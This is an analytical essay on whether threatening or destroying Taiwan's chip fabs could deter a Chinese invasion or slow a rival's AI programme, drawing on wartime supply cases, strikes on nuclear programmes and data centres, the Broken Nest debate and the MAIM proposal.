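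Olson's larger example was British food. Before the Second World War, Britain imported nearly two-thirds of its calories. By 1942 it was importing food at half the rate of the war's first nine months, yet calories eaten per person stayed about the same. Farmers grew more, and the government rationed luxuries but never bread or potatoes.

Olson criticised economic models that assume fixed proportions, in which a factory that loses 30% of one input loses 30% of its output. His criticism also applies to estimates that assume the scarcest stage sets the output of AI chips, because they leave out substitution. Huawei, for example, designed its 950PR to do without high-bandwidth memory. Buyers cut off from Taiwan would look for similar ways round the packaging shortage, and some of their chips would be slower but still useful.

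But Olson also argued that substitution works well only in a rich economy, where every good has many uses that people can give up, and only when enough of the supply survives to cover the uses they can't. Too little synthetic oil survived to cover those essential uses.

For advanced chips, the answer depends on whether the goal requires new chips or can be met with existing ones. Nearly all installed compute would survive a war over Taiwan, and much of it does work that a government could postpone, such as making advertisements and entertainment. A user who needs computing for a few important jobs is therefore in much the same position as Britain was with food. A programme that has to keep more than doubling its compute is closer to Germany with oil. In the middle case, chip production falls to 3% of normal after six months, and no other product does the same work as well.

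The United States faced a loss of that size in early 1942, when Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia cut it off from 97% of its natural rubber. No available substitute worked well in tyres. The government rationed gasoline, largely to save tyres, and paid for a new synthetic rubber industry. By 1944, about two years later, the new plants were making about as much rubber as the country had used before the war, though the shortage had restricted its armed forces in the meantime. Replacing advanced chips would probably take longer, because a chemical plant is much quicker to build than a fab and rubber doesn't have to be redesigned for each customer.

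### Osirak and other attacks on nuclear programmes

Bombing a research programme raises a further difficulty, because the scientists keep what they know and can try another route. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. It was a single building, and Iraq never replaced it. If the aim was to stop Iraq from making plutonium at the reactor, the raid succeeded.

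It is much less clear whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Several senior American officials later credited it with saving the United States from facing a nuclear-armed Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Critics, including the political scientist Richard Betts, argue that the reactor was a poor route to a bomb because French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. After the raid, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. By widely cited figures, its programme grew from about 400 scientists and technicians to 7,000, and Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon when the 1991 war interrupted the work.

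Iraq might have started the secret programme even if Israel had left the reactor alone, since it was already at war with Iran and had reasons to want a bomb. But the timing and the sudden increase in effort suggest that the raid at least hastened Saddam Hussein's decision. The raid destroyed one visible facility, and a larger, hidden programme replaced it. On balance, the critics seem to have the better case.

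Osirak is only one case among many. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which attackers targeted nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Kreps and Fuhrmann, in *Attacking the Atom*, ask whether such bombing affects proliferation. The cases vary a good deal, as these three show:

| Target | What the victim did next | Outcome |
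|---|---|---|
| Heavy-water plant at Vemork, Norway, 1943–44 | Germany restarted it within about two months of a sabotage raid, but gave it up after an air raid | Germany never had a working reactor, for this and other reasons |
| Unfinished reactors at Bushehr, Iran, 1984–88 | Iran looked for a new foreign builder and signed with Russia in 1995 | The first reactor supplied power in 2011 |
| Reactor at Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Syria cleared the site | No known attempt to rebuild |

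The longest delays came where the target country depended on foreign help to build the plant. Syria had North Korean help with its reactor, and Iran could not finish its Bushehr reactor until Russia agreed to build it. Iraq's secret programme relied more on its own scientists, although it also bought equipment abroad. China's chip industry falls between these cases because it has its own engineers but uses Dutch lithography machines.

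### The 2025 strikes on Iran

Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed the uranium enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The strikes wrecked much of Iran's enrichment equipment, and Israel killed several leading nuclear scientists.

Official estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme differed widely. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months. In July the Pentagon's spokesman said one to two years, probably closer to two. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. These estimates are partly compatible, because restarting a few machines is a much smaller task than restoring the whole programme.

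Iran's uranium stockpile made the estimates still less certain. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors could not confirm afterwards where it was, and the strikes on the plants would not have destroyed any that Iran had already moved.

Iran did not give up enrichment as a policy after the 2025 strikes. Within two weeks it suspended cooperation with the inspectors, which made its programme harder to monitor. By early March 2026 it was at war with Israel and the United States again, so no one can observe how long the 2025 strikes alone would have delayed the programme. The estimated delay of a few months to two years is therefore unlikely to narrow much.

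### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

In the first days of the 2026 war, Iranian drones hit several data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting.

Backup sites gave weak protection when they were in the same war zone as the sites they backed up. AWS divides each of its regions into separate groups of data centres, called availability zones, so that if one fails, the others keep working. In Bahrain, the strikes damaged several zones and effectively took the whole region offline, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of its three zones in the Emirates.

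Most customers had meanwhile moved to other AWS regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. The company as a whole hardly suffered, and AWS took in a record $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Cloud computing is spread across many countries, and a customer can copy software to another site far faster than a chip company can move a design to another foundry.

The damaged sites recovered much more slowly than the customers did. Six months after the attacks, AWS was still replacing equipment and had given no date for restoring full service. A data centre is simpler to build than a fab, but it needs power, cooling and costly servers, and few companies would hurry to put new servers somewhere that might be attacked again.

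Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. There is no sign that they ended that support or drove the company out of the Gulf, if those were their aims. AWS said it remained committed to its customers in both countries, and the war was still going on in November. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, the Emirates considered building data centres underground, which would be a way to adapt to the threat without giving in to it.

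### Whether the war disrupted chipmaking

The same war cut off part of the supply of helium, which fabs use for cooling. Qatar normally produces about 30% of the world's helium and ships it through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran closed. Iranian strikes on Qatar's infrastructure reduced the supply further, according to St. John (2026) in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*.

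Taiwan's fabs looked especially vulnerable and, by the usual reasoning about essential inputs, should have been in serious trouble. Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports, which include helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026). A physicist told Marketplace that neon could do the same job in a fab but might cost 10,000 times as much (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026).

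There is little sign that chip production suffered. By July the United States, the world's largest producer, had become the main source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). SK Hynix said early in the war that it had enough stock and several suppliers. A chemist who spoke to Marketplace in November had not heard of any chip plants closing, although Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, said that one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries. Nvidia's sales kept rising through October, so any loss of AI chips was too small to notice.

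Olson's argument explains most of this. The world lost only about a third of its helium supply, and chipmakers can outbid people who buy helium for party balloons because helium is a very small part of a chip's cost. American helium is the same as Qatari helium, so a fab can change suppliers without redesigning anything. Lost chips would be much harder to replace, either by outbidding other buyers or by changing suppliers.

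The helium shortage also led governments to restrict exports. Russia did so in April to protect its own supply, and China followed with a temporary ban on 10 July, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *China's temporary helium export ban*. A country with spare chips or packaging lines might well do the same after a loss of Taiwan, so estimates that pool the capacity of every friendly country are optimistic.

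### Attacks as evidence about deterrence

Physical damage and deterrence should be judged separately. A threat succeeds if its maker never has to carry it out, so an attack means either that nobody made a threat or that the threat failed. The Allies bombed Schweinfurt to reduce German weapons production, not to enforce a warning. In 2025, by contrast, President Trump had publicly threatened to bomb Iran if it refused a nuclear deal. Iran kept enriching uranium, so the threat had failed before the bombing began.

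A list of attacks leaves out the threats that worked, which makes deterrence look weaker than it is. Iran may be an example. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that international pressure had led it to stop its nuclear weapons work in 2003, the year of the invasion of Iraq. It is hard to tell how much the fear of attack contributed.

Research that includes attacks governments considered but never made reduces this bias. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor international condemnation did much to deter attackers. States accepted serious consequences when they believed that a particular country's nuclear weapons would seriously threaten them. Although these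 findings concern nuclear weapons, they suggest that economic costs alone may not stop a government that sees its security at stake.

Iran's position before the 2026 war was more like a threat against fabs. Iran had warned for years that if attacked, it would close the Strait of Hormuz, a route with few substitutes, which would hurt the whole world economy. The threat was credible, since Iran did close the strait and caused real damage, but it did not prevent the war.

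Cutting off a supply can provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. The United States stopped selling oil to Japan in 1941 to restrain its expansion in Asia. Japan's leaders saw their reserves running down and chose to go to war while they still had fuel.

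## Can a threat to Taiwan's fabs deter an invasion?

A threat to destroy Taiwan's fabs has to meet three conditions to deter an invasion. It must make the harm to China from invading outweigh what Beijing expects to gain, Beijing must believe that someone would carry it out, and Beijing must be able to avoid the loss by staying at peace. Iran's warning about the Strait of Hormuz was credible, but the threatened harm wasn't great enough to stop its enemies. The American oil embargo failed to deter Japan partly because Japan was already losing the oil and couldn't get it back simply by not attacking.

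### The silicon shield and the "Broken Nest"

The idea that chips protect Taiwan is much older than the AI boom. Craig Addison, a journalist in Hong Kong, wrote of a "silicon shield" in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000), when Taiwan was the third-largest maker of information technology hardware, after the United States and Japan. He expected this to give the island some protection because the digital economies of rich countries ran on such hardware. The world now depends on Taiwan for fewer kinds of product but has fewer alternatives. Eyck Freymann, who studies China, told UALR Public Radio (2026) that Taiwan makes 99% of the Nvidia processors that train the newest AI models.

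Taiwan's chip industry can shield it from invasion only if other countries would come to its aid. A valuable industry can give them a reason to, but it can also tempt an invader. Taiwan is often compared with Kuwait, whose oil was important enough for the United States to fight over. That oil was also one of the things that attracted Iraq, and American forces drove Iraq out only after it had invaded.

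*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip industry if China invaded, so that China would have less reason to invade. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how any egg could stay whole beneath a broken nest. The article was the US Army War College's most downloaded paper of 2021, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics.

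McKinney and Harris assumed that the United States could no longer count on stopping an invasion. They thought that China's forces could probably take the island even if Americans fought for it, and that a war between two nuclear powers would be ruinous whoever won. They also thought that Beijing was finding it harder to wait, because Taiwan's people were moving away from union with China. They therefore looked for a punishment that didn't depend on an American threat to go to war.

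Under their plan, Taiwan would prepare to destroy TSMC's plants and announce that it would never let an enemy have them. Because Beijing might doubt this, they suggested a mechanism that would destroy the plants automatically once an invasion was confirmed. The United States and its allies would announce plans to evacuate Taiwan's chip engineers and give them refuge, so that China would not capture them either. Taiwan would also threaten China's own chip plants, and the United States would lead a ban on chip exports to China. China would then run short of chips during the war and for years afterwards.

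According to the article, this would hurt because China depends on imports, with Chinese production meeting only 6% of the country's demand for chips in 2020. A later book by the same two scholars gives 16% for that year, probably because that figure includes foreign-owned fabs in China. By either figure, China relied heavily on imported chips, although most of them were older types that other countries also make.

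McKinney and Harris never claimed that the threat to the fabs would be enough by itself, though most of their critics have discussed only that threat. They combined it with better defences, a prepared resistance movement and a warning that China's neighbours would rearm, perhaps with nuclear weapons. They also wanted Washington to state plainly that it didn't support independence for Taiwan, so that Beijing wouldn't think waiting meant losing the island for good.

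### How much the threat would add to the cost of war

David Sacks, a Taiwan specialist (not the White House adviser of the same name), doubts that chips have much influence on Beijing. In *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in May 2023, he argues that China would want Taiwan just as much if it were a poor farming society. He also argues that a Chinese government that chose to invade would already have accepted the economic costs.

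McKinney (2024) replies in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* that this argument explains why China wants Taiwan but not why it has waited for 75 years. He thinks it has waited because the losses from an invasion would have outweighed the gains, and that chips are now part of that calculation. He cites Chen Wenling, the chief economist of a Chinese research centre under the state planning agency, who said in June 2022 that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Another Chinese commentator, Chen Feng, called Taiwan's chip industry a possible springboard for China's economy. McKinney accepts that two commentators don't settle the matter. Chinese censors removed Chen Wenling's remark, which may mean that officials disagreed with it or only that they didn't want it discussed.

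McKinney is right that the damage China expects from an invasion can still affect whether it acts on an old ambition, but that doesn't show that losing chips is a large part of that damage. McKinney, Harris and Chan (2022) debated this in *Broken Nest*, a podcast that shares the article's title. Eric Chan, a strategist at US Air Force headquarters, argued that Xi Jinping had repeatedly accepted economic damage for political ends, as in the crackdowns on Hong Kong, technology companies and private tutoring, and that he would worry far more about food and fuel than about chips. Chan added that an invasion would probably wreck the fabs even if nobody set out to destroy them. Harris answered that certain destruction would deter more than possible damage, and mentioned press reports that American intelligence believed Xi was concerned about access to Taiwan's chips.

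How much the threat adds depends on what would have happened to the fabs without it:

added cost = fall in China's chance of ending up with working fabs × value of working fabs to China

Suppose Beijing thinks it has a 20% chance of capturing the fabs intact and keeping them supplied, and the threat lowers that chance to 5%. If working fabs would be worth $1 trillion to China, the threat adds $150 billion to the expected cost of an invasion, less than 1% of China's yearly output. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cut China's output by nearly 17% in the first year, or more than $3 trillion at today's output. With the same probabilities, working fabs would have to be worth more than $20 trillion for the threat to add as much as the war would cost anyway.

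The probabilities and the $1 trillion are invented, and a government that expects AI to decide the balance of power might value the fabs much more highly. But such a government might also welcome their loss, because it would slow American AI more than its own. For most plausible values, the threat adds little to a very large cost. It could still change the decision if Beijing were almost evenly divided, and McKinney himself describes the gain in deterrence as "on the margin".

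### Whether China could run captured fabs

Nobody would need to destroy the fabs if China couldn't run them. Sacks points out that they need constant support from foreign suppliers, including the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and that Washington could forbid these companies to help. Taiwanese officials have made the same argument. Chen Ming-tong, then the head of Taiwan's intelligence service, told lawmakers in October 2022 that China might capture the golden hen but wouldn't get any golden eggs, and that Taiwan had no plans to disable the plants. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had already told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factories "not operable".

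McKinney thinks that Chinese engineers would eventually work out how to make the chips. They had already surprised outsiders by making fairly advanced chips with older lithography machines. McKinney and Harris (2024) report in *Deterrence Gap* that about a tenth of Taiwan's chip specialists had moved to China by 2019, and they expect that Beijing could bribe or coerce many of the others into working for it.

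Sacks's argument is stronger for the next few years, and McKinney's for the longer term. A fab cut off from parts and service would lose output within months, and its EUV machines would be the hardest to maintain. China is trying to build its own, but *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) cites assessments that it will not have a working one before 2030. Captured fabs would therefore do little for Chinese AI this decade. But Beijing also plans for 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic, and by then its engineers might have learned a great deal from machines captured intact.

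An embargo also has to last, and a government can lift one when its voters or companies complain. The best argument for destroying the fabs instead is that it can't be undone. Collins and Erickson (2023), in *Silicon Hegemon*, doubt that America's allies, or its own technology companies, would cut off a TSMC under Chinese control if Beijing offered to keep selling them chips. They note that for more than a year after Russia invaded Ukraine, Washington avoided serious sanctions on Russian oil for fear of the cost at home. Losing TSMC's chips would hurt far more than such sanctions.

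Collins and Erickson focus mainly on a takeover without an invasion. In their scenario, set in 2027, China holds months of live-fire exercises around Taiwan, insurers warn ships away and the island runs short of food and fuel. Chinese state investors then offer to buy 51% of TSMC, and Beijing promises to protect the shipping routes once the sale goes through. They consider this unlikely but worth planning for. An automatic mechanism that waited for a confirmed invasion would not be triggered, since no troops would have landed. They recommend stronger Taiwanese defences against a blockade and legal barriers such as a "golden share", which would let Taiwan's government veto a takeover. They also want the United States and its allies to be ready to impose sanctions or break the blockade.

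### Who else would pay

Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, objected in 2023 that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy about $2 trillion within a year. McKinney replies that an invasion would already have done enormous damage, so destroying the fabs would add less than her figure suggests. That is probably true, but it weakens his own case, because if a war would stop the fabs anyway, destroying them would also add little to China's losses. The threat can deter Beijing only to the extent that carrying it out would also do extra harm to everyone else.

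In AI, destroying Taiwan's fabs would mostly harm the United States and its partners. American AI companies get nearly all their new chips from TSMC, while Huawei now gets most of its processor dies inside China. Taiwan would suffer most, because its people would lose their most important industry as well as their self-government.

Some prominent Americans have said that the decision to destroy the fabs shouldn't be left to Taiwan. Elbridge Colby wrote in 2023 that it would be "insane to let TSMC fall into China's hands untouched" and that this was "not just a Taiwanese decision". In 2024 he called disabling or destroying TSMC "table stakes", the minimum to be expected, if China was taking over the island. Data Center Dynamics collected these statements. Colby made them before he became the Pentagon's head of policy in 2025, and they are not evidence of a government plan.

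Robert O'Brien, national security adviser in President Trump's first term, had also argued for destroying the fabs. He compared it to Britain's attack on the French fleet in 1940, which kept the ships out of German hands after France surrendered. That attack came too late to deter Germany from invading France, so the comparison shows how far his purpose was from deterrence. Destroying the fabs could serve O'Brien's and Colby's purpose even if the prospect of it had failed to deter an invasion.

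Sacks calls this kind of talk a gift to Chinese propaganda. In February 2023 Chinese state media began describing an American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, used the phrase the next month. In May, Taiwan's defence minister said that Taiwan would not let the United States blow up TSMC. Sacks also fears that Taiwanese people will be less willing to resist China if they think their main supporter would wreck their economy.

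McKinney blames much of the reaction on disinformation, which usually left out that the destruction would follow a Chinese invasion. He stresses that he and Harris wanted Taiwan's own leaders to make the threat, with American support. That is a fair defence of their article but not of Colby, who said that the choice wasn't Taiwan's alone. The division could also do more harm than the threat does good, because if the Taiwanese resisted less, China could expect a shorter war with smaller losses. That reduction might easily exceed the small loss that the threat to the fabs had added.

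### Who would carry out the threat

Once Chinese troops are landing, the threat has failed, and destroying the fabs can no longer prevent the invasion. If Taiwan's leaders expect to win, they will need the fabs to rebuild the country. If they expect to lose, the people who stay will need the jobs. The leaders might still want to keep the fabs out of China's hands, but their original reason for the threat, deterring an invasion, will be gone. Beijing can foresee this before it invades, so it may doubt that Taiwan would carry out the threat.

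The silicon shield gives Taiwan another reason to hesitate. In the podcast, Harris described the chip industry as "a commitment device to keep the free world in" and proposed turning it into one that keeps China out. It is hard for the industry to do both, because intact fabs give foreign governments a reason to help save them. If Taiwan destroyed the fabs in the first hours of a war, it would remove that reason when it most needed help.

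An automatic mechanism for destroying the fabs is meant to work even if Taiwan's government would hesitate to destroy them itself. But if the government can turn the mechanism off, the threat is no more believable than one the government would have to carry out itself. A mechanism that nobody can turn off could destroy the country's main industry in peacetime because of a false alarm, and an elected government would find that risk almost impossible to defend to voters. Taiwan's officials have denied having any plans to destroy the fabs.

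A foreign company and its government could carry out a milder version of the threat. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded, and that the Dutch government had simulated an invasion to judge the risk. Taiwan's technology minister implied that remote disabling was possible when asked about it. McKinney welcomed the report because a third party that doesn't depend on Taiwan's fabs for its livelihood should find it easier to disable the machines, although he doubts that this would work reliably in a war.

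However, a disabled machine might later run again. Disabling machines is therefore less harmful to Taiwan and more believable as a threat, but it also gives Beijing something to hope for or bargain over. Such a threat seems to become more believable only as it becomes less severe, and McKinney argues elsewhere in the same essay that the deterrent is strongest when the outcome is permanent.

| Who would act | Reason to act after an invasion | Main reason for doubt |
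|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's government | To deny China the fabs | Taiwan's people need the industry, and intact fabs may attract help |
| An automatic mechanism | It needs none | False alarms, takeovers without an invasion, and who can turn it off |
| United States | To keep advanced chips from China | It would be attacking a partner and losing its own supply |
| ASML and the Dutch government | To keep EUV machines from China | It may not work in wartime or may not be permanent |

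Beijing therefore has little reason to expect Taiwan to destroy its fabs deliberately. It has much better reason to expect them to stop working for other reasons, such as war damage, power cuts, missing parts or the departure of key staff. Any deterrent effect of this expectation already exists without anyone making a threat.

### What export controls do to the threat

The threat works as a punishment only if China has something to lose, and American policy has been reducing what it would lose. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the machines that make them. McKinney and Harris argue in *Deterrence Gap* that a China without access to TSMC's best chips has little reason to fear their loss. They would have preferred to keep China dependent for as long as possible and hold the cut-off in reserve. The weakening of this deterrent is one of four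 trends that led them to put the chance of an invasion within ten years near the top of a range from 51% to 80%. In a survey they cite, only 10% of specialists thought an invasion likely in that time.

McKinney and Harris offer Sweden in the Second World War as a precedent for their plan, but its experience fits this argument well. Sweden prepared to wreck its iron mines if Germany invaded, and it also sold Germany millions of tons of ore a year for most of the war. Germany had other reasons not to invade, and the threat may have mattered little. But the bargain at least made sense because Germany could get the ore by leaving Sweden alone, whereas China can't get Taiwan's best AI chips by leaving Taiwan alone.

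*Deterrence Gap* cites the halving of China's share of TSMC's business as evidence that China's stake is shrinking. By TSMC's published figures, Chinese customers provided about 20% of its revenue in 2019 and about 11% in 2024. Most of that fall came after Washington stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei and before October 2022. But TSMC grew so fast that its sales to Chinese customers rose from about $7 billion to about $10 billion. China's share of revenue measures how much TSMC depends on China, while how much China would lose depends on how many of its chips come from Taiwan and how easily it could replace them.

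China's recent behaviour gives McKinney partial support. Self-sufficiency in advanced chips is a central aim of its current five-year plan, and in September 2026 its regulators were considering a proposed ban on using foreign foundries for advanced chips. The ban would remove much of China's remaining stake in Taiwan's fabs, and McKinney predicted that controls would lead to this. But Beijing could also want the ban to give Chinese foundries more customers or to prepare for a war, and the proposal alone doesn't show which.

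Washington has meanwhile been loosening some of its controls. It lifted restrictions on chip design software in July 2025 and eased the licensing of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026. Pham and Scholten report that it later cleared H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance. TSMC makes the H200, so these sales give China somewhat more to lose. But the effect is limited. Chips that have already arrived would keep running after a war began, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI computing power.

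On balance, the threat to Taiwan's fabs has lost much of its force for AI chips, as McKinney expected, but it has lost less for the chips in China's phones, computers and exports. China would need time to replace those chips, though it could make many of the simpler ones itself.

Export controls also make the fabs more attractive to capture. If China can neither buy the best chips nor learn to make them, seizing the plants may look like the only way to catch up, and McKinney and Harris say the silicon shield then becomes a "Silicon Magnet". McKinney concludes that the controls make a threat to destroy the fabs more necessary, even though they weaken it as a punishment. The threat would now work mainly by denial, by convincing Beijing that it would never get working fabs. But denial matters only if China could otherwise have run them. If Sacks is right about foreign supplies, Beijing has little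 to gain from capturing the plants, so the threat denies it almost nothing.

### Whether supply-chain chokepoints prevent wars

In Pham and Scholten's version of the silicon shield, the foreign suppliers matter more than TSMC. TSMC depends on foreign chokepoints, which they define as stages where one company or country has a near-monopoly on an input that buyers can't replace. It needs American design software, Japanese chemicals, and ASML's lithography machines, which need German lasers and optics. Pham and Scholten call this arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together. If TSMC could make chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, they argue, China would have more reason to invade, because it could capture everything it needed.

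Pham and Scholten's evidence comes from a journal study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026). Older research mostly examined whether countries that trade more fight less. Pham and Scholten examine what countries trade, particularly whether the goods contain inputs from other countries. A conqueror can seize an oil field and pump the oil, but a captured factory is worth much less if its foreign suppliers stop delivering.

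The study tests this by applying qualitative comparative analysis to international crises and whether they escalated. In this method, researchers record which conditions were present in each case and look for combinations that regularly go with an outcome. A case study of chips and the relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington then illustrates the mechanism. The study concludes that complex supply chains generally promote peace, and that bringing production home can unintentionally make peace less secure.

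The choice of crises suits the Taiwan question fairly well. McKinney and Harris expect that an invasion would probably follow a series of crises, so it is useful to know what keeps a crisis from getting worse. The study also includes crises that ended peacefully, which a list of wars would leave out.

Even so, it gives only weak support to a claim about Taiwan. Countries that share complex supply chains also tend to be rich and often have the same allies, and either could explain why their crises stay small. The method can account for these conditions, but it identifies patterns and doesn't measure how much a chokepoint lowers the risk of war. Very few past crises can have resembled this one, in which a government claims all of its opponent's territory and the world's most important factories stand on it. The case study doesn't settle the question either, because American military power and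 the difficulty of an invasion would explain the absence of a war equally well.

In *The Chain of Peace*, their essay for a wider audience, Pham and Scholten go further and call Western-led supply chains "the most reliable deterrence" available. The study's published conclusions don't support that ranking, because they compare complex supply chains with ordinary trade, not with armed forces. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) more cautiously treats China's dependence on foreign chip technology as one possible economic deterrent, and military strength, with the will to use it, as a core component of deterrence. Pham and Scholten acknowledge that war could still happen, and that someone who expects it soon might reasonably prefer strict export controls now to interdependence later.

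The study doesn't test a threat by a country to destroy its own industry. If anything, its argument supports Sacks over McKinney, because a conqueror who can't get foreign inputs gains little from intact fabs. A threat by foreign suppliers to stop deliveries also has practical advantages over a Taiwanese threat to destroy the fabs, because Taiwan wouldn't have to promise to ruin itself and the suppliers could resume deliveries if China withdrew. The Netherlands and Japan have already joined the United States in restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China, so Beijing has some reason to believe they would do it again. But those restrictions also leave the suppliers less to threaten to withhold.

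## Can a threat to fabs deter a rival's AI programme?

China might threaten Taiwan's fabs to slow American AI, and the United States might threaten China's fabs to slow Chinese AI. Each would be trying to make the other government hold back its AI programme rather than its army. The best-known argument for threatening AI projects is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which is mostly about data centres.

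### What MAIM threatens

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They worried that a state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, might invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. The rivals couldn't trust a promise never to use those weapons, so they would sabotage the project before it got that far. If every state expected this, none would try to race ahead. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

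The sabotage they describe ranges from covert cyberattacks to possible strikes on data centres. The paper treats fabs mainly as something to protect, and urges the United States to make more AI chips at home in case China moves against Taiwan. In a later essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) come closer to treating fabs as a target. They argue that the supply chains for the best AI chips are so delicate that a strong state could cut off production for "months or years". This is one of several reasons they give for why AI projects are vulnerable, and they don't discuss which stage a state would block or what would happen next. By the replacement estimates given earlier, a short blockade would disrupt production for months, and destroying Taiwan's fabs would disrupt it for years.

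MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial. A government is supposed to hold back because it expects rivals to stop its project from succeeding, whether or not they also punish it for trying. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That is a discouraging precedent for deterrence, because Iran kept enriching uranium until the bombing began.

### Data centres and fabs as targets

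Destroying a data centre removes computing power at once, whereas destroying a fab only stops the rival from adding chips or replacing the ones that fail. The table compares the two using the earlier model, assuming that computing power grew 2.5-fold a year before the attack, that the rival has two months of chips in stock and that there is no substitute production. Each figure is a share of the computing power the programme would have had on that date without the attack.

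| Time after the attack | Half of installed compute destroyed, fabs intact | All fabs stopped, installed compute intact |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 50% | 100% |
| 3 months | 60% | 92% |
| 6 months | 68% | 73% |
| 1 year | 80% | 46% |
| 2 years | 92% | 18% |

Losing half its chips would hurt the programme more than losing the fabs for the first six or seven months. After that, losing the fabs would hurt more, and the difference grows quickly. Recovery is probably slower than the data-centre column shows, because new chips need buildings and power, and Amazon's damaged sites in the Gulf were still out of full service after six months.

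A threat to fabs is most useful when an AI breakthrough is still years away, which is also when the danger is least certain. If a company were six months from a breakthrough when the fabs stopped, it would still have about three-quarters of the computing power it had planned on. It could make up the difference by moving chips from other work, so the strike would come too late. If the breakthrough were three years away, the same strike might delay it by years, but a government would find the attack hard to justify because nobody could be sure that the breakthrough was coming.

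A strike on Taiwan's fabs would harm carmakers, phone companies and hospitals around the world, including those of the attacker and its allies, whereas a strike on data centres mostly harms their owners and customers. A rival might doubt that any government would attack the fabs over a technology whose effects were still in dispute.

Threatening fabs does avoid one practical objection to MAIM. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, criticised the proposal soon after it appeared. One of them argues in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. There are far fewer advanced fabs, and most of those that supply American AI are outside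 the United States. China could therefore do great damage to American AI's growth without attacking the United States itself, though it might still end up at war with the United States over Taiwan.

### What the rival would have to stop doing

A threat can deter only if the rival knows what to avoid. MAIM's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development entirely by themselves. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that this line is too vague because a country could approach superintelligence in small steps, each looking much like the last. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague lines can also deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

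Gradual escalation works better against data centres than against fabs. A state could begin with a minor cyberattack on a data centre, see how its rival responded, and go further if necessary. The early attacks would show the rival what the state would not tolerate. Wrecking Taiwan's fabs would leave little room for escalation, and the rival would learn what the state would not tolerate only after losing them.

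A recursion is also the wrong red line for a fab threat, since it runs on chips the rival already has. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If it took months, a fab strike at the start would change almost nothing. A limit on how much computing power a country installs would be a more suitable red line. It would be fairly easy to monitor, because chip companies publish their sales and large data centres are hard to hide. But it would be only loosely related to the danger, because the same chips run advertising systems and train frontier models, and better algorithms could take a country to superintelligence while it stayed under the limit.

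The table lists other objections from Wildeford and Delaney and from the RAND critics, with Hendrycks and Khoja's replies. The last column shows how each argument applies to fabs.

| Objection | Reply | Applied to fabs |
|---|---|---|
| The victim may not know who attacked | Sabotage works whoever did it | Hardly arises, because everyone would know who had blockaded or bombed Taiwan |
| Attacks may fail, or the owner may rebuild | Protecting a project costs time and money | Rebuilding takes years, but existing chips keep running |
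| The victim may retaliate | Start small and escalate in steps | A blockade has steps, but destruction has hardly any |
| Poor intelligence may cause a premature attack | Any race to superintelligence carries this risk | A mistaken strike would take years to put right |

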